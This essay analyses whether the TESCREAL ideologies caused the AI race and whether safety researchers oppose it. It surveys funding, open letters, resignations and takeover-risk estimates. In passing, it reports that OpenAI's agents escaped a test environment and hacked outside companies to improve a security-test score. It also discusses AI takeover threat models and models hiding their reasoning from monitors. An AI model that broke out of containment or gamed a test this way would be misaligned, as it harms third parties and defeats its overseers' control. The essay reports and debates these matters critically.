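Tallinn also has regrets. He invested in DeepMind and Anthropic partly to encourage them to be careful, but he told Semafor in April 2023 that this approach had failed and that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work. Paul Christiano has fewer regrets. At OpenAI he helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that made ChatGPT pleasant to talk to, and he wrote in January 2023 that he thought the safety benefits had outweighed the small amount of time lost. Hinton told the New York Times that year that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

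Altman made the same excuse, that AI would be built anyway, in his first email to Musk, and Amodei makes it in his essays. If it is true, these people did not cause the race, and Torres's explanation matters much less than Torres thinks. The founders also couldn't comfortably believe that their companies changed history. If it is false, the founders were wrong about the main reason they gave for going ahead, and they share the blame for a danger they saw coming.

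### Chips, states and other companies

Better computers explain much of the timing. In 2012 two of Hinton's students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Sutskever, one of the two, told Musk in July 2017 that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. A month earlier, he had explained that OpenAI needed much more hardware because researchers could now spread one large experiment across many chips. Until recently nobody could do this, he said, so a university could keep up with Google. He thought the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. Anyone who noticed this change had a reason to raise a lot of money, whatever they hoped for in the distant future.

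The wish for a *general* system, which chips don't explain, is much older than the Extropians. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Transhumanists didn't invent this ambition, but they kept it alive after most academics had grown embarrassed by it.

States were also competing early. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent his co-founders an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and outlined a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a government project. A year before China published its plan, DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, which made a deep impression in China. The rivalry between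 states may therefore be partly due to DeepMind, which Thiel and Tallinn helped to fund.

Torres's word "every" is the easiest part of the claim to refute. Mark Zuckerberg set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has spent years ridiculing the idea that AI will wipe people out. The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in China in 2023 to pursue AGI, he says mainly out of curiosity, and has no known connection to any of the seven movements. Alibaba sells goods and cloud computing. Torres could reply that such companies are not major, which is hard to believe, or that they only followed the leaders, which is partly true. Zuckerberg did not announce AGI as Meta's goal until January 2024, when OpenAI had already made it respectable.

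### Would there have been a race anyway?

Far more of the money for keeping the race going has come from large technology companies than from people who worried about existential risk.

| | Early money from people linked to the seven ideologies | Later money from technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Most of the first £2 million | Google bought it for a reported £400 million in 2014 |
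| OpenAI | $38 million from Musk, $30 million from Open Philanthropy | Microsoft: $1 billion in 2019, about $13 billion in all by 2023 |
| Anthropic | About $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies, plus most of $124 million | Amazon: $8 billion by the end of 2024 |

Demand for AI products explains the industry's growth after ChatGPT's release very well, but it can't explain the founding of DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015, when there was almost nothing to buy. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, Google's managers declared a "code red", and Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion. If every TESCREAList had resigned from the industry in 2024, shareholders would have hired replacements. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms*, argues that the industry now uses fantasies of technological dominance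 to hide its financial weaknesses and resist regulation. That may fairly describe some recent advertising, but it can't explain what Altman wrote privately to Musk in 2015.

Several things would have to be true for there to have been no AI race at all without these ideas. No ordinary investor would have backed a general AI company, even after 2012, when neural networks began to win contests and chips kept getting faster. Google would never have developed large language models, or never have released them, although its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017 while working on translation. Meta and the Chinese companies would have had to hold back too, and no government would have funded the work instead.

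Without the TESCREAL movement, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies would probably not all have held back from starting an AI race for long. If, for illustration, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies as a group each had an even chance of starting one by 2030, and those chances were independent, the probability of no race would be one in eight. The chances were not independent, since all three relied on the same published research and similar chips, so the probability of no race could be a good deal higher. But anyone who thinks the movement was necessary has to argue that each of the three was very unlikely to start a race without it.

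It is much more plausible that the race would have started later, with other companies in front. Google, for example, announced a conversational system called LaMDA in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT, but kept it from the public because of concerns about false answers and the company's reputation. Without pressure from OpenAI, Google might have kept waiting. Its internal discussions of LaMDA from 2021 and 2022 would be the best evidence of how long it would have waited.

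## Do safety researchers oppose the race to superintelligence?

Several people who helped the AI companies get started now want governments to stop them, or at least slow them down. Other safety researchers are just as worried about extinction but still work at those companies. Researchers from both groups have signed public statements since 2023. Exactly what they asked for matters, because a person can warn that AI might kill everyone without asking anybody to stop building it.

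### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Bengio's name came first on a list that grew to more than 30,000, but no leading company paused. Musk also signed, though he had registered the company xAI about two weeks earlier, so his signature is poor evidence that he wanted a slower race.

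Gebru criticised the letter, although she also thinks companies should not be building AGI. She and three colleagues who had written an earlier paper with her on the dangers of language models replied that the letter's writers worried about imaginary future minds and ignored the exploitation of workers and the theft of data. A pause would have slowed the companies she criticises, so she was objecting mainly to the signatories' reasons.

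Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in Time, he proposed a worldwide halt with no end date and no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Governments would lower it over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. He also wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

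The one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May 2023 was much easier for companies to accept. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. They agreed that the risk deserved the world's attention but promised nothing about their own work, so they could continue building AI.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present the case for stopping the race made by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They see no reason for progress to end at human ability. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. They argue that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that developers would very probably give it the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. The Go example supports the claim about ability but not the claim about goals, on which most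 of the argument depends. Researchers who are less sure that training will produce the wrong goals can accept everything else and still put the risk nearer 10% than 90%.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made a similar case in a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and added details about enforcement. They suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight chips fit in a single server, while the leading companies use hundreds of thousands. They would also forbid publishing research that makes AI training more efficient. This would severely restrict science, but without it a limit on chips would gradually stop working.

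A month later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories wanted it kept at least until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among the first signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject, and few of them can have been Extropians.

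### What company employees asked for in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for slowing AI down if that became necessary. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

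These employees asked for a way to slow AI development but left open when to use it. The request is sensible, since nobody can enforce a slowdown that nobody can verify, but it falls far short of a call for prohibition.

| | What the signatories asked for | Company heads who signed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Musk |
| May 2023 statement | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
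| October 2025 statement | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | None of these four |
| July 2026 statement | Government support for tools to slow AI down | Amodei, at least |

Apart from Musk in 2023, the heads of the companies have signed only what would not have stopped them.

Jacob Coxon left the AI industry. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023.

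Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so his job was to make models more capable, though he is often described as a safety researcher. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate under such competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would have to. So he was accusing the companies of taking part in a reckless race more than of any particular misconduct.

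His demands were milder than Yudkowsky's. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he urged other employees to rethink their work. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, he hoped that a recent "warning shot" would make agreements between the leading American laboratories more realistic, and thought that in extreme circumstances it might be necessary to temporarily stop improving models.

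Coxon appears to have meant his warning, though sceptics often treat such warnings as advertising. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he still owns OpenAI shares, which would lose value if investors took him seriously. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, saw what appeared to be a coordinated effort by people in the TESCREAL movement to publicise the resignation. Perhaps there was one, but that wouldn't show the warning was false, since people also coordinate to publicise true warnings.

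Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction and said this could happen in the next few years, as Newport reported, but neither he nor Hubinger resigned.

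### Christiano's warning and the unreleased models

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own make the important decisions, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. If development continued as fast as possible, he thought the chance of a takeover was about even.

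A week later, on a podcast, he called on developers to stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He argued that if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival state that had stolen its methods could carry on without it, so every improvement made before the companies fix their security makes a later pause harder (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He estimated that fixing their security would take months, perhaps as long as a year.

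This argument is unusual because it treats competition with other countries, the most common reason for going faster, as a reason to wait. Someone who cares only about American security could accept it without believing in takeovers. Christiano said that he spoke as a private citizen and that his view was not widely held. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but evidently didn't expect them to agree. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reported that Christiano expected progress to accelerate because AI now contributes to the research.

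In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees told her they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

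The two dozen sources were anonymous and too few to show what most of several thousand employees think. They also disagreed about what to do. Some were debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. That wouldn't slow the race and might speed it up, since the companies use their models for AI research. A company that released nothing could still build a superintelligence. Anthropic's spokesperson made part of this point when telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

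### Why worried researchers stay

The usual reason for staying is that somebody else would do the work less carefully. Stanciuc reports Coxon's view that his colleagues saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. In his reply, Hubinger adds that he thinks Anthropic is trying its best. A researcher who believes both things may reasonably conclude that resigning would not reduce the company's computing power but would leave it with one fewer employee who worries about the hazards.

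When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, he wrote that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined anyway because he thought he could do useful work on how Anthropic's models ought to behave. He might be wrong about his influence, but it would be odd to call him a supporter of the race.

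But one weakness of the argument for staying is that it would apply to almost anyone at almost any company. It also leaves out what the company gains from a respected safety team, which reassures regulators, attracts recruits and may improve the product, as Christiano's training method did. An employee could guard against fooling herself by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as a model that hides its reasoning from monitors or a release over the safety team's objections. If she then stayed anyway, she would at least know that her reason for staying had changed.

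It is hard to say how many safety researchers want a pause. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a speed slower than the current one, and about 38% chose a faster one. Most of the respondents were not safety specialists, and they answered before models began breaking out of their tests. The 1,324 signatures of July 2026 are not a survey either, because nobody knows what the employees who didn't sign were thinking. A useful survey would put particular proposals to safety researchers, such as Christiano's halt and the October 2025 prohibition, and compare answers from inside and outside the companies.

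### Company heads who say they want to slow down

Some AI company executives share researchers' concerns about the pace of AI development. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Amodei called for pacing in a September essay and repeated the point when Anthropic went public in November.

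Competitors can't simply agree to slow down, however, because antitrust law restricts agreements that leave customers with less or worse products. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

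The subscribers allege in their lawsuit that the companies agreed to slow down, while the sceptics say the executives' talk of slowing down is only marketing. Both can't be right, because if the companies had really agreed to slow down, the executives meant what they said. Neither side has proved its case, since a lawsuit is an allegation and several people can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything.

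The executives' position could be consistent. If two companies would each prefer that both slow down rather than both race, but would hate to slow down alone, each would keep racing while asking for a rule that bound the other. If each would stop once it could see that the other had stopped, they need only a reliable way to check, which "Pacing the Frontier" requested. But if each would prefer to race ahead while the other waits, as in a true prisoner's dilemma, inspection is not enough and somebody has to punish cheating. A company's response to a specific enforcement proposal would therefore reveal more about its wishes than another essay on pacing.

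OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown some signs of restraint. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could delay its models, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. These measures probably cost money, but they are temporary, and both companies still intend to build more capable systems.

### Would they welcome an aligned superintelligence?

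Open letters cannot refute Torres's argument that many safety researchers object only to a *misaligned* superintelligence and would be delighted with an aligned one that ended the human species.

Torres supports this with a history of the field. People in the early TESCREAL movement realised that the technology they were counting on to create posthumans could also kill everyone. In a 2000 Wired article, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed banning it, but a permanent ban would have meant giving up utopia, and would itself have counted as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. So Yudkowsky and others set out to make superintelligence safe enough to build. On Torres's account, an "aligned" system is one that delivers the posthuman future, and the aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived" therefore broadly favour human extinction.

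Extinction here doesn't have to mean that anyone dies. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who would hand the world over to machines from a larger group who want posthumans to be "transformed versions" of ourselves. If everybody uploaded their minds, *Homo sapiens* would be gone even though each person had, in some sense, survived. Most readers who hear that someone favours extinction will imagine something much worse, so the word misleads them unless the writer explains it each time. Torres also worries that people who didn't want to be uploaded could end up at the mercy of far more powerful beings, though nobody has asked for their consent.

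The weak point in this argument is the meaning of "aligned". Most researchers use the word for a system that does what its developers or users intend. If they told such a system to cure malaria and otherwise leave people alone, it would do so without creating posthumans. Even on Bostrom's definition of catastrophe, a superintelligence could avoid *causing* one without producing utopia, because humanity could still decide to stay as it is. Torres has shown what some of the field's founders hoped alignment would make possible, which differs from what the word means to people who work on alignment today.

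We can infer very little about people's deeper values from their opposition to misaligned AI. In a 2025 paper, Torres sorts views about human extinction into three kinds. "Equivalence" views hold that extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example if it involves suffering or early death. "Further-loss" views also count the loss of everything that would have come afterwards as bad. "Pro-extinctionist" views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. People with either of the first two kinds of view would oppose a machine that kills eight billion people, and even some pro-extinctionists would object to the killing. To tell them apart, one has to ask what they would want if alignment were solved.

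Yudkowsky's answer supports Torres. He has written of a "glorious transhumanist future", and he and his colleagues oppose superintelligence built with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding this agenda behind concern about safety. Calling it hidden is strange, because Yudkowsky has been publishing his hopes since the 1990s, though someone who reads only the 2025 book could easily miss how far they go. Torres also points out that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would happen in 2021. That is a good reason to distrust his dates, but he was a teenager then, and Hinton and Christiano developed their fears independently of that forecast.

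Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Torres knew as a graduate student, is a less clear case. In 2025, he and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the happier one, superintelligence is aligned and people set off to settle the solar system. He and his colleagues warned that they were not recommending the decisions that lead to it. The ending still suggests what he would consider a good outcome, and it is fairly close to the future Torres describes, except that the settlers are human.

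Christiano told his Toronto audience that a takeover would be terrible even if nobody died, because it would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". Someone content to see posthumans replace us by force could not say that. But in a 2018 essay, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", he considered whether AI systems that flourished on their own terms might be worthy successors, and called this a plausible plan B. He was very uncertain about the answer, and he meant the plan for after people had lost control, not as a reason to give up control. Torres could fairly cite the essay as evidence that such ideas circulate among safety researchers, but it doesn't show that Christiano wants the species to end.

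For others, the reply hardly works. Hinton admitted in Toronto that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming that neural networks cleverer than people would be a good thing. He no longer assumes this, and he proposes giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, which would be pointless if AI were going to replace people. Bengio founded an organisation in 2025 to develop AI that has no goals of its own. In their statements of September 2026, Coxon and Hubinger wrote about people being killed and said nothing for or against posthumans.

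Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and organised the May 2023 statement, makes an accusation much like Torres's. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published the day after Coxon resigned, Hendrycks (2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. This partly supports Torres, because a prominent insider confirms that people with such views work at the companies. But it also means that a leading safety researcher considers those views a danger to be fought, so a critic would be wrong to count him among the pro-extinctionists because of his field.

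The October 2025 statement poses another difficulty for Torres. Its signatories would keep the prohibition in place until the public wanted superintelligence, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. A researcher who signed in good faith has agreed to let the public veto the posthuman future, though she may privately hope they don't. Torres would prefer to abandon superintelligence for good and could reasonably worry that a conditional ban might one day end, but the two policies would be identical until then.

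### Policy, values and membership

To learn whether a researcher opposes the race, a legislator should ask whether the policy the researcher supports would stop the leading companies, including any that employs the researcher. The researcher's private hopes about the year 3000 don't affect the answer. Yudkowsky's treaty and the October prohibition would both stop the companies. Christiano's halt would temporarily stop one important part of the work. "Pacing the Frontier" would stop nothing by itself, so someone who signed it could either oppose the race or want to win it safely.

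Long-term hopes for superintelligence matter much more to someone deciding whom to trust with the terms for lifting a ban. If only Yudkowsky's circle could judge when superintelligence had become safe, it would matter that its members want to build it eventually. That is a good argument for giving the decision to a wider group, and the signatories of the October 2025 statement have already accepted it.

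Yudkowsky and Hinton both oppose the race, but Yudkowsky fits every definition of a TESCREAList, while Hinton, by Gebru's account, never belonged to the bundle. So neither resigning from an AI company nor fearing extinction determines whether someone belongs to it. Coxon's friendships in London's Rationalist scene are better evidence of membership than anything he wrote when he quit, but even they don't show what he hopes will happen if superintelligence turns out to be safe.
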